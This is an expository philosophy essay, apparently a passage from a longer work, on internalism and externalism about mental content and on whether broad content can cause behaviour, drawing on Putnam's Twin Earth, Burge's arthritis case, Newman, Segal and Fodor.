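# Internalism About Mental Content and Mental Causation

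## What the dispute is about

Internalism and externalism about mental content are two views in the philosophy of mind about what determines the content of a person's thoughts. The content of a thought is what it represents. When Oscar believes that there is water in his glass, the content of his belief is that there is water in the glass, and the belief is true if there is and false if there is not. Desires, hopes, fears and intentions have content too, and different kinds of mental state can have the same content, as when Oscar both believes and hopes that it is raining. Internalists think that the content of Oscar's thoughts depends only on how things are inside him. Externalists think that it can also depend on the world around him, or on his history in that world.

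Externalism raises a problem for mental causation, the production of behaviour by thoughts. Oscar is thirsty, believes there is water in the glass, and reaches for it. It seems obvious that he reaches because of what he believes. But nerves and muscles move his arm, and they respond to what happens inside him. If the content of his belief depends partly on things outside him, it is hard to see how that content could help cause the movement.

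### Intrinsic properties, duplicates and supervenience

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, while an extrinsic property depends partly on the thing's surroundings or history. The shape of Oscar's glass is intrinsic, but its being within his reach is extrinsic, since the glass would lose that property, without itself changing, if Oscar walked into the next room. A precise definition is hard to give, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes, but a rough test is enough for most purposes: an exact copy of a thing must share its intrinsic properties and may lack its extrinsic ones.

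The same test works for people. A duplicate of Oscar matches him in every internal microphysical respect but may live in different surroundings. Dualists, who think that minds have non-physical intrinsic properties, would require a duplicate to match in those too. Content internalists hold that duplicates must have thoughts with the same content, while content externalists hold that the contents can differ. Philosophers often state internalism as the claim that the facts about what a person thinks supervene on that person's intrinsic properties, which means that the facts cannot differ unless the properties do. Content that all duplicates share is called narrow, and content that depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history is called broad or, by some authors, wide.

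Internalists agree with everyone else that surroundings affect what people think. Oscar, for example, learned about water from rain and wells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates this kind of influence with cancer, which can be caused by radiation from outside, though having cancer is still an internal physical condition. A mark on the skin, by contrast, is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect copy would not be one. The dispute is over whether beliefs are like cancers or mosquito bites in this respect.

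Externalists need not say that every thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. It is hard to imagine surroundings in which Oscar's duplicate would not share his belief that something exists. Knowledge clearly does depend on the surroundings, because Oscar can know that it is raining only if it is raining. The controversial cases are beliefs, desires and intentions, which people can have whether or not the world matches them.

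### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism is the Twin Earth thought experiment in Putnam's (1975) *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam imagines a distant planet almost exactly like Earth, except that a different liquid fills its lakes and falls as rain. People there call the liquid "water", and it tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long, complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would suppose at first that the word "water" means the same on both planets. After some chemistry, they would report that on Twin Earth it means XYZ.

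Putnam then moves the story back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet could have done that chemistry. Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, and his counterpart, Twin Oscar, are alike in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still applied to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, just as the word did on each planet in 1950. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", since what a word applies to does not depend only on what is going on inside the speaker.

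Putnam argues that "water" did not cover every clear, drinkable liquid in 1750, because of how people explain such words. Somebody points at a glass and says "this is water", meaning that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The explanation fails if the glass contains something other than water. Scientists may take a very long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. So an Earth speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Later chemistry would have exposed the mistake without changing the word's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports that Eddy Zemach objected to this step in 1976. He argued that pointing at the liquid "around here" would not have singled out H2O so long ago, and that Putnam had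 merely stipulated that it did.

Putnam's conclusion was about words. He described Oscar and Twin Oscar as being in the same psychological state, and concluded that such a state does not settle what a word applies to. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts. When Oscar says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst. When Twin Oscar makes the same sounds, the truth of his belief depends on XYZ. Twin Oscar has never seen water, drunk it or heard anyone speak of it, so it would be odd to credit him with beliefs about it. When each man reaches for a glass, Oscar believes that his contains water, while Twin Oscar believes that his contains a different liquid, twin-water.

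The water example is flawed because water makes up about 60 per cent of the human body, so a man with XYZ in his cells is not a duplicate of Oscar. The argument does not depend on water, though. In another of Putnam's stories, molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is here, people there make their pots and pans from it, and the two metals have swapped names. A metallurgist could easily tell the pans apart. Oscar and Twin Oscar, who know no metallurgy, could not, but they still mean different metals by "aluminium".

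Putnam gives another example, based on his own inability to tell an elm from a beech. He said his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" applied to elms. He then imagines a molecule-for-molecule double on a planet where the two words are switched, so that the double means beech when he says "elm". Unlike the water example, this one doesn't involve a substance that the human body contains. Philosophers have still kept the water example, probably because it is the easiest to remember, and mostly agree to overlook the water in Oscar's cells.

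### The arthritis case

In Putnam's water story, the difference lies in the natural world. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a case where the difference lies in how other people use a word.

The case has three steps. First, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom of it. He also thinks it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this cannot be right, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

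Second, Burge imagines that the patient has the same physical history from birth until he first reports his fear. He has the same diseases, sensations and internal events, and he hears and utters the same word forms at the same times. The only difference is that doctors, lexicographers and informed laymen in his community also apply the word "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

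The third step is to interpret the imagined situation. In that community the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how else the patient could have acquired the concept of arthritis. So he has no beliefs about arthritis there. When he says "I have arthritis in the thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true, whereas his belief in the actual situation is false. The content of his thoughts differs between the two situations, although everything inside him is the same.

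If Burge is right, many concepts besides those of natural substances have broad content. He gives similar examples about sofas and contracts, and people rely in much the same way on others who know more than they do about many things. The third step is the argument's weak point, if it has one. Internalists can reply that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh never had the concept of arthritis, and so has the same slightly different concept in both situations.

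A modest majority of philosophers favour externalism about mental content. In the latest survey of academic philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, held in 2020, 58.12 per cent of the 1,514 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards externalism and 26.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Those figures include people who endorsed more than one answer. Without them, externalism has 53.83 per cent and internalism 21.93 per cent, and the remaining 24.24 per cent gave some other response. Another 271 respondents skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. The question offered only the two labels, so a philosopher who thinks that beliefs have both broad and narrow content could reasonably have picked either or both.

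### Causing something in virtue of a property

If externalists are right about Oscar, his belief can still be an event or state in his brain, and it can still cause his arm to move. But we then have reason to doubt that it does so in virtue of its content.

An event has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to a given effect. A man steps on a yellow banana peel and falls because it is slippery. The peel's color is irrelevant to his fall. Another example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* is closer to the worry about thoughts. Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze was both a loud noise and an emission of a virus, so strictly speaking the loud noise caused Bob's cold, although its loudness played no part in making him ill.

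People ordinarily assume that a belief's content is causally relevant to its effects. In an example from PhilPapers, somebody puts a bucket over a fire because she believes that the water in it is frozen. Her belief has this effect because its content is that the water is frozen, rather than that it is steaming hot. The fear is that content may turn out to be causally irrelevant.

A property is causally efficacious when a cause produces its effect in virtue of having that property. It is explanatorily relevant when citing it helps to explain the effect. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reserves "efficacy" for events and speaks of the causal "relevance" of properties.) A property can be explanatorily relevant without being efficacious. For example, we can help explain why a spot on Oscar's arm is swelling by saying that it is a mosquito bite, but certain chemicals under the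 skin produce the swelling. If a surgeon had put the same chemicals in the same place, the arm would have swollen just as much even though there would have been no bite.

The usual illustration of the worry about extrinsic properties is a counterfeit banknote good enough to get a drink from a vending machine. The paper's size, design and texture trigger the machine. A genuine note also comes from the official mint, but that property is extrinsic because it concerns the note's history, and the machine would deliver the drink for the same piece of paper wherever it came from.

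Oscar's belief seems to be in the same position as the genuine note. If the liquid in the lakes were different but Oscar were the same inside, his arm would still move in the same way. Twin Oscar is in effect an example of this, since his belief has a different content and he reaches just as Oscar does. If a property makes a difference only when the effect would have been absent without it, the broad content of Oscar's belief appears to make no difference.

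It is less clear how far the comparison extends. The manufacturer designed the machine to respond to paper and ink, but a bank that traces a note to somebody's garage will treat it differently from a genuine one, and people do not value counterfeits as they value real money. The vending machine therefore shows only that one extrinsic property made no difference to one effect. Extending this to all extrinsic properties requires a general principle about causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons that philosophers have offered for one. The first is that causation is local, so distant or past things can affect what Oscar does only by changing something inside him. The second is that we compare causal powers by holding the circumstances fixed. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than somebody who fails to lift them on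 Earth. Similarly, Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and Twin Oscar does not, but they would get the same liquid from the same tap.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The problem can now be stated as a conflict between three claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour in virtue of their ordinary content, the content that we report when we say what somebody believes or wants.
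2. Only intrinsic properties are causally efficacious.
3. Much ordinary content is extrinsic.

Oscar believes that there is water in the glass. If this belief moves his arm because of its ordinary content, and only intrinsic properties can make a causal difference, then that content must be intrinsic. But if Putnam's argument also applies to beliefs, the content is extrinsic, because an intrinsic duplicate of Oscar can lack it. So at least one of these three assumptions must be false.

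Strict internalists deny that ordinary content is ever extrinsic. They hold that Oscar and Twin Oscar believe the same thing, and that Putnam and Burge have misdescribed their own cases. Supporters of the two-content view accept their descriptions but add that every such thought also has a narrow content, which Oscar and Twin Oscar share. They can say that thoughts cause behaviour in virtue of this narrow content, but they have to deny that thoughts do so in virtue of their ordinary content.

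Other philosophers accept only broad content. Some of them reject the restriction to intrinsic properties and count broad content as a cause like any other. Others say that the brain causes Oscar's arm to move, and that broad content is explanatorily relevant in that it helps explain why he behaves as he does. They give up the claim that behaviour happens in virtue of content, if behaviour means bodily movement. Still others give up that claim altogether and look for other causes of behaviour.

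Philosophers draw different conclusions depending on which claim they are least willing to give up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines externalism with the claim that only intrinsic properties are causally relevant, and concludes that content has no causal relevance to behaviour, which is a form of epiphenomenalism. In an influential 1987 argument, Jerry Fodor was more confident that content causes behaviour than that all content is broad, so he concluded that there must be narrow content.

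### Physicalism and the exclusion worry

An externalist can accept physicalism, the view that everything is physical or consists of physical things. She can say that the content of Oscar's belief supervenes on physical facts, as long as these include facts about his surroundings and history as well as his brain. Similarly, a genuine banknote is a physical object, though examining the paper alone cannot settle whether it is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious reason why physicalism should require more than this broad kind of supervenience.

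Externalism may still rule out some forms of physicalism. McGinn and Burge have argued that it refutes the view that each mental state is identical to some brain state. Their reason is that Oscar's brain state would have been the same in different surroundings but his belief would not, so the two cannot be identical. Donald Davidson answered with the example of sunburn. A particular sunburn is plausibly identical to a certain state of the skin, even though that state would not have been a sunburn if something other than the sun had produced it. If Davidson is right, Oscar's belief can be an inner state with an extrinsic property, and the same worry about its content arises.

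Physicalism raises a different worry, and writers on mental causation sometimes conflate the two. According to the exclusion principle, if a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property is causally relevant to that effect, except in cases of overdetermination, where two independent causes are each sufficient. If some property of Oscar's brain is sufficient to move his arm, every mental property distinct from it seems superfluous. This worry applies to narrow content as much as broad content, and to pains as much as beliefs, as long as they are distinct from their physical basis. A strict internalist who has shown that Oscar and Twin Oscar share all their thoughts must still answer it, as must an externalist who has shown that extrinsic properties can be efficacious.

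## The view that all content is internal

If strict internalists are right, Oscar and Twin Oscar believe the same thing when they reach for their glasses, so there is no need to explain how the liquid in distant lakes could help cause their arms to move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would probably agree with strict internalists if they considered the issue. Descartes argued in his *First Meditation* that a person could have all the same perceptions and beliefs in a world completely different from the one he thinks he lives in. This argument seems to presuppose that the content of perceptions and beliefs does not depend on the world.

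But the view has some startling consequences. Suppose stray particles in outer space happen to form a duplicate of Oscar. The duplicate floats there for a few seconds and dies, never having drunk from a glass or met another person. A strict internalist has to say that the duplicate shares all of Oscar's beliefs, including the belief that water quenches thirst. Gabriel Segal, who defended strict internalism in a 2000 book, uses a case like this to explain what internalists are committed to.

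Segal compares content with properties like being liquid or brittle. Water is liquid because its molecules hold together only loosely, and china is brittle because of irregularities where its crystals meet. We explain such properties by a thing's parts and the relations between them, and Segal thinks content depends on the parts of a person in a similar way. If he is right, content is at least the kind of property that could affect an arm's movement, much as being liquid affects whether something pours.

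### Newman's condition

Newman (2002) argues in *Causal efficacy and externalist mental content*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, that only a strong version of internalism is compatible with our commonsense belief in mental causation. Newman starts from the condition that if a property F is efficacious with respect to an event E, then F "cannot be instantiated in virtue of any property G" that is itself, other things being equal, sufficient for E. In other words, if something has F because it has G, and having G is already enough for the effect, then F did not help to produce the effect.

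The "because" in that last sentence means "in virtue of", not "caused by". When a spark starts a fire that destroys a house, the spark may have been sufficient for the destruction, but it only caused the fire to be hot. The fire is not hot in virtue of the spark, so the condition does not imply that its heat is causally idle. The mosquito bite on Oscar's arm is different. The spot is a mosquito bite in virtue of containing certain chemicals that a mosquito put there, and any spot that contains those chemicals, with that origin, will swell, other things being equal. By Newman's condition, being a mosquito bite is therefore not efficacious with respect to the swelling, which seems right.

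The condition is also narrower than the exclusion principle, which covers any two distinct properties. If two gunmen independently fire fatal shots at the same moment, neither shot is fatal in virtue of the other, so the condition needs no exception for overdetermination.

Applied to Oscar's belief, it counts against broad content as follows.

1. Let E be the movement of Oscar's arm, and let F be the property his brain state has of being a belief that there is water in the glass.
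2. If externalists are right, the brain state has F partly because of its neural properties, N, and partly because of a history, H, that connects Oscar with H2O. It has F in virtue of having both N and H.
3. N is sufficient for E, other things being equal. Twin Oscar's brain state has N without H, and his arm moves in the same way.
4. Whatever has both N and H has N, so having both is also sufficient for E.
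5. Oscar's brain state therefore has F in virtue of a property that is itself sufficient for E. By Newman's condition, F is not efficacious with respect to E.

An externalist might object that H is an irrelevant addition. N is enough to move the arm, so N combined with any other fact, such as the price of tea, would also be enough. But on the externalist's own account, H is part of what makes the belief a belief about water. Her better reply is to question what the effect is supposed to be. N may be sufficient for Oscar's arm to move, but it is not sufficient for him to reach for water, since Twin Oscar has N and reaches for something else. The condition also raises a problem for internalists, because it seems to make narrow content causally irrelevant too unless that content is identical to N.

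Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that broad content does not cause Oscar's arm to move. An externalist could accept this by giving up the commonsense belief that Oscar reaches in virtue of what he believes. Newman wants to keep that belief. He also defends the intuition that only intrinsic properties are efficacious, against externalists who reply that extrinsic properties are everywhere. He rejects the two-content view, which he calls the "Middle Way". In *The good, the bad, and the irrational* (2004), he argues that the ideas behind Fodor's premises are mutually inconsistent, and that we must choose between internalism and externalism "full-stop".

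### Searle and the weaker grade of internalism

Strong internalism, as Newman understands it, is the claim that duplicates must be alike in every mental respect. If one man believes that Aristotle was wise, then anyone who matches him particle for particle believes it too, even in a world where Aristotle never lived. Newman attributes a weaker form of internalism to John Searle, among others, and argues that it is untenable. Searle's answer to Putnam does fall short of strong internalism, although he has been as hostile to externalism as anybody.

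Man Without Qualities' *Searle on externalism* (2012) is a blog interview in which Searle grants that Putnam refuted one theory of meaning. He agrees that we cannot define water by listing properties, as a clear, colourless, tasteless liquid. He suggests that the definition instead has a causal and indexical component. (An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "this", which picks out different things depending on who uses it, where and when.) On this definition, water is anything that is the same liquid as whatever is causing *this* visual experience.

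On this account, Oscar's thought about the water in front of him is partly about his own experience of it. *Where After All Are the Meanings?*, a defence of Searle against Putnam, specifies that the thought concerns one particular experience, a token, and not merely a type of experience that other people could also have. Twin Oscar has an experience of the same type but a different token, caused by XYZ. So the two men's thoughts have different contents and apply to different liquids. Searle can still say that meanings are in the head, because each man's experience is in his own head and his thought determines which liquid it applies to through that experience.

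However, Searle cannot say that duplicates have thoughts with the same content. This matters for causation because Oscar's and Twin Oscar's arms move in the same way, even though their thoughts are about different experiences. Which of two exactly similar experiences a thought is about seems to make no more difference to an arm's movement than which liquid is in the lakes. Searle's defenders could reply that the two thoughts have something in common, since each man thinks of the liquid causing *this* experience, and that this common part causes the movement. But they would then have to explain what the common part is. If it is a content, they have accepted either strict internalism or the two-content view.

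### Water and phlogiston

Newman's argument is a reason to think that something is wrong with the Twin Earth and arthritis cases, but it does not show what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Segal among the philosophers who deny that these cases show that any content is broad.

The simplest answer to Putnam, in the spirit of a 1991 article by Crane, is that Oscar and Twin Oscar share a concept that applies to both liquids. In 1750 Oscar knows nothing about molecules, so he might reasonably count as water anything that fills lakes, falls as rain, quenches thirst and has no taste. XYZ would then count as water. On this view, later chemists would have kept the word but given it a stricter meaning.

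Externalists think this gets Oscar's concept wrong. People who knew no chemistry assumed that water had a hidden nature that explained how it looked and behaved, just as people identify a disease by its symptoms and assume that it has an underlying cause. The chemists who announced that water is H2O appear to have discovered something about the stuff their grandparents had meant by "water", which would not be so if the word had simply changed its meaning.

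According to the encyclopedia, if some of the stuff that people on Earth called "water" had turned out to be H2O and the rest XYZ, the word would have applied to both. This does not help internalists much, though they may welcome the suggestion that nothing in Oscar's concept excludes XYZ as such. Whether Oscar's word covers XYZ would then depend on what is in lakes he has never visited, and a duplicate of Oscar could live where the lakes contain something different.

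Segal's more interesting argument concerns kinds that do not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance that things supposedly gave off when they burned. Phlogiston does not exist, so the chemists cannot have got their concept from contact with it. But they did have a concept, since they reasoned with it and we need it to explain some of what they did. So at least some concepts of natural kinds do not depend on contact with the kind.

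Segal then argues that the same goes for kinds that do exist. People who think a kind exists draw the same inferences and perform the same actions whether or not they are right. If we can explain what the phlogiston chemists did without mentioning real phlogiston, it is natural to suspect we can explain why Oscar reaches for his glass without mentioning real water.

The example of phlogiston is a serious problem for externalists who hold that nobody can have a concept of a natural kind without some connection to that kind. But externalists do not have to hold this. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, argues that Twin Earth cases do not establish necessary conditions for having particular concepts, and gives counterexamples to several proposed conditions. An externalist who agrees can accept that the chemists had a concept of phlogiston and still say that Oscar's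 concept of water differs from Twin Oscar's. She can also say that the concept of phlogiston depends indirectly on the chemists' surroundings, because they explained phlogiston as something that wood and metals contain, and their concepts of wood and metals may well be broad.

The remaining claim, that real kinds make no difference to reasoning and action, is plausible, but it supports strict internalism only if content is whatever explains reasoning and action. Segal does use "content" in this way, to mean cognitive content, the properties of a thought that account for its role in psychological explanation. Somebody can believe that water boils at 100 degrees without believing that H2O does, even though water is H2O, so the substance a belief is about cannot be all there is to its cognitive content. Putnam and Burge were interested in what words apply to and when beliefs are true, and it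 is not obvious that the content that determines these things must also explain reasoning and action. The phlogiston argument is compatible with the view that there are two kinds of content, and according to the encyclopedia, Segal uses separate arguments against that view.

### Does the patient have the concept of arthritis?

Burge's patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Segal finds it odd to say that someone who believes this has the concept of arthritis, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Segal suggests that the patient has a different concept, which the patient mistakenly associates with the English word "arthritis". The patient would have had the same concept if the doctors around him had used the word more loosely, so his thoughts have the same content in both situations. His mistake is about the word, and his belief about his leg may even be true.

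Segal supports this by comparing the patient with his doctors. For the doctors, "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" express a single concept. The patient understands both expressions well enough, but he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh and would hardly say he has inflammation of the joints there. He therefore has two concepts where the doctors have one. If so, being a fairly competent speaker who is willing to defer to the experts is not enough to acquire their concept.

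Externalists can deny that the doctors have only one concept. A medical student who learns that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints learns more than that arthritis is arthritis. If even an expert can think of the disease in two ways, the patient's doing so is no evidence that he is thinking of something else.

The patient's reaction also matters. He accepts the doctor's correction and asks what else could be wrong with his leg. If he had been using a private concept that covered the ailment in his thigh, the doctor would have corrected only his English, and he could have replied that he still had the ailment he was worried about, whatever its name. Instead he treats the doctor as an authority on the disease. Segal could say that the patient then gives up his private concept and adopts the doctor's, but the patient probably would not think he had changed concepts.

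Bryan Frances (2016) presents and criticises this kind of answer to Burge, which philosophers call the "dual concepts" objection. Much of its appeal comes from the idea that a sensible man would not believe he had an inflammation of the joints outside his joints. But sensible people can be wrong about basic matters. People once thought whales were fish, and we do not conclude that they lacked the concept of a whale. Segal has to explain why being in the joints belongs to the concept of arthritis while being a mammal does not belong to the concept of a whale. Externalists can treat both as facts that a person might get wrong while still thinking about arthritis or whales.

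Another problem for Segal's view is that it implies the patient does not really believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. His actual belief is hard to put into English, because no English word applies to exactly the cases he has in mind. Presumably this is very common, since most people have slightly wrong ideas about many things. Brian Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, accepts something like this. He thinks that the clause after "believes that" in a belief report mainly concerns socially shared concepts and the things they refer to, and is not especially informative about how the person conceives of those things. So a doctor's report that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh can be perfectly good without capturing the psychological content of the belief.

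This makes the internalist reply to Burge much more plausible, but a strict internalist should hesitate before using it, because she set out to show that beliefs cause behaviour in virtue of the content we ordinarily report. If our reports describe shared concepts but private content causes the patient to call his doctor, she has saved mental causation by making a different content the cause, as supporters of the two-content view do openly.

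### Indexical propositions

Newman finds a different mistake in the externalist cases. Propositions are the things that people believe, and philosophers usually assume that each one is true or false without qualification. Newman argues that there are also indexical propositions, which are true or false only relative to particular people, places or times. Suppose that Oscar believes it is raining in Manchester and his cousin believes it is raining in Leeds, and each would just say "it's raining". On the usual view, they believe different things. If there are indexical propositions, they may both believe the same thing, which is true relative to Manchester and false relative to Leeds.

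According to Newman, the standard arguments for externalism assume that there are no indexical propositions, which can be true relative to one thinker and false relative to another. Suppose that Oscar and Twin Oscar, his counterpart on Twin Earth, each believe that a certain glass, which contains H2O, has water in it. Oscar's belief is true and Twin Oscar's is false. Externalists infer that the two beliefs differ in content, because the same content could not be both true and false of the same glass. But the inference fails if both men believe something like "this is the liquid that fills the lakes around here", and if that is an indexical proposition. They would then share one belief, which is true relative to Oscar and false relative to Twin Oscar. Searle would instead include each man's own experience in the content of his thought, so that the contents differ. An indexical proposition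 does not include the thinker, who affects only whether it is true.

Newman thinks that our commonsense belief in mental causation requires at least some indexical propositions. A well-known case from John Perry shows why one might think so. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. Ball explains in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that Perry stopped and fixed his sack because he had acquired a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". If he had forgotten his own name, he could have believed all along that Perry was making a mess and kept walking. Anybody who stops to check his own sack for this reason seems to believe the same thing that Perry did, although each belief is about a different shopper.

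But we don't have to say that. Perry himself distinguished what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. Shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which explains why they behave alike, but they believe different things. An externalist can say the same about Oscar and Twin Oscar.

Indexical propositions also fit some cases better than others. It is fairly natural to suppose that Oscar thinks of water as the liquid around here, but less natural to suppose that Burge's patient thinks of arthritis as the disease that people around here call "arthritis". The patient is worried about his leg and may not be thinking about language at all. It is also unclear whether something true only relative to a person can be what we ordinarily mean by a belief.

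### Content and experience

Some internalists start from consciousness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson have argued that the phenomenal character of a person's mental life, meaning what it is like for him, is enough to give many of his thoughts and perceptions content, which philosophers call phenomenal intentionality. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same experiences, so if Horgan and Tienson are right, much of the content of their thoughts is the same. Farkas asks in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* whether surroundings can shape a concept simply by being there, or only by affecting how the world appears to us and how we think about it. The chemistry of water made no difference to how anything appeared to anyone in 1750, so if the second view is right, it is hard to see how that chemistry could have given Oscar and Twin Oscar different concepts.

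This gives internalists a positive account of where content comes from, but it is not clearly a defence of strict internalism. Horgan and Tienson accept that some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, also have broad content. Philosophers also dispute whether experience depends only on what is in the head. In a 2007 thought experiment, Justin Fisher describes a human and an alien whose heads are exactly alike for a moment but whose histories and surroundings are very different. Fisher thinks these differences are so great that their minds must differ in almost every way, including what their experiences are like. *Something Mental Is Just in the Head* replies to Fisher and defends internalism by arguing that a variant of his example supports it.

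Phenomenal intentionality helps with mental causation in one respect. If Oscar's experiences are intrinsic to him, their content is not open to the objection that it lies too far away to move his arm. But whether the felt character of an experience causes anything is at least as controversial as whether content does. When Oscar reaches for the glass, the neural properties of his experience seem sufficient to move his arm, so its felt character looks superfluous unless it is identical to some of those properties. Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality doubt that anyone can explain consciousness in physical terms, which makes the identity harder for them to accept. Beliefs that Oscar is not conscious of when he reaches pose another difficulty. He has believed for years that water quenches thirst, and he presumably reaches partly because of that belief, though it may never cross his mind.

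## The view that thoughts have two kinds of content

The patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh calls his doctor, and so does his duplicate in the other community. According to the two-content view, Burge is right that the two men have different beliefs, because our ordinary reports describe broad content. But the view adds that their beliefs share a narrow content, and that both men call because of it.

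The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position moderate internalism and notes that "moderate externalism" would be an equally good name. Its supporters give up the claim that Oscar reaches for his glass because his thought has the content we ordinarily report. They also have to explain what the other kind of content is, which has proved hard.

### Fodor's 1987 argument

Fodor's book *Psychosemantics* (1987) contains the most influential argument for the view. He wanted to defend commonsense psychology, our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. He thought its collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species" (quoted in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of the book by Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991). To prevent this, in his view, one has to show that a respectable science could recognise states that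 are true or false (or, like desires, satisfied or not), that cause things, and that mostly obey the generalisations of common sense, such as that thirsty people tend to reach for what they believe is a drink.

His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour in virtue of their content.
2. A science that explains things by their causes should classify them by their causal powers.
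3. The thoughts of duplicates have the same causal powers.
4. The thoughts of duplicates can differ in broad content.
5. So the content in virtue of which thoughts cause behaviour is not broad. It must be a content that duplicates share.

Common sense supports the first premise, and Twin Earth supports the fourth, which Fodor accepts at least for the sake of argument. He defends the second with a story about a dime. Call every particle in the universe an H-particle while the dime lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Fodor can then change every particle in the universe from one kind to the other by turning over his dime. As Egan reports in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991), he thinks that a physics with these kinds in it would be "mad", since being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can cause. Fodor does not object to extrinsic properties as such.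 Being a planet is extrinsic, but it affects a thing's path and therefore what it can bump into. (In a 1991 article he tried to say in general which extrinsic properties matter to causal powers and which do not.)

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Fodor's basic reason for it is that a person's surroundings can affect what the person does only by affecting the person's nervous system. He calls this a contingent fact about how God made the world. If Oscar and Twin Oscar have nervous systems that are exactly alike, it seems their thoughts must be able to produce exactly the same effects.

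But Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts don't always have the same effects. When Oscar calls for water, somebody brings him H2O, and when Twin Oscar makes the same sounds, he gets XYZ. Fodor replies that we must compare causal powers across contexts and not within them. Two things have the same causal powers if and only if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow.

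The astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon shows why this rule is sensible, since we can find out whether she is stronger than somebody on Earth only by comparing them in the same place. In Fodor's own example, you can lift your chair and he cannot lift his, but only because somebody has nailed his to the floor, so the difference does not show that you are stronger. Similarly, if Oscar asked for water on Twin Earth, he would get XYZ, just as Twin Oscar does.

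The rule is harder to apply to another kind of effect. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar both say "Water boils at 100 degrees", but XYZ boils at 101. Then Oscar has said something true and Twin Oscar has said something false, so if saying something true is an effect of a thought, their thoughts have different effects. Moving the men does not remove the difference, since Oscar would still be talking about H2O when he stepped off the spaceship.

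Fodor replies that, by this argument, Oscar's brain state would also have different causal powers from Twin Oscar's, because it too leads him to utter the sentence. Fodor considers this conclusion "grotesque". Jones and colleagues answer that a brain state might cause Oscar to utter some words, and he might say something true by uttering them, without the brain state having caused him to say something true. Fodor also has a longer reply, but Jones and colleagues admit that they do not understand it, and report that he told them he was not always sure how it worked either.

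Another of Fodor's examples, which he credits to Ned Block, is more persuasive. A psychologist wants to know why people prefer some foods to others. Oscar and his duplicate are alike inside, but the people around the duplicate use the word "brisket" for a slightly different range of meats. If the psychologist counts the two as having different preferences, she will have to list genes, early training and the neighbours' language as sources of variation. Fodor thinks it absurd to include the language. That seems right if the subjects taste unlabelled samples in a laboratory, but it is less clear for a man who orders brisket by name because he has heard that it is healthy.

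### Needing narrow content and having it

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that narrow content exists. Jackson and Pettit (1993), in *Some Content is Narrow*, complain that arguments of this type show only that content "had better be narrow" if it is to explain what psychologists want it to explain. Somebody who doubts that thoughts have any narrow content can accept everything Fodor says about causal powers and conclude that thoughts do not cause behaviour in virtue of content at all.

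Jackson and Pettit agree with Fodor that some content is narrow, but they consider his premises open to serious objection and want to defend the claim without them. They also see little hope in the most direct strategy, finding a sentence of the form "S believes that P" that is true of a person if and only if it is true of all her duplicates, because Twin Earth cases are too easy to construct. A case for narrow content that is independent of Fodor's has to start from something that content already does, not from what a future science might need.

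Philosophers have proposed at least two roles for narrow content. One concerns rationality, and the standard example is from Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France and forms a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to England, learns English from the people around him without translating it, and forms a belief he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. The broad contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre has not reasoned badly, and he could not discover the contradiction just by thinking. Kripke offered no solution. A natural suggestion is that Pierre thinks of London in two ways, and that his beliefs have different narrow contents even though they are about the same city.

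Pierre's case supports a kind of content that divides beliefs more finely than broad content does. That does not show that this content is narrow. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be, but he sees no reason why that description should depend less on Pierre's surroundings than an ordinary belief report does.

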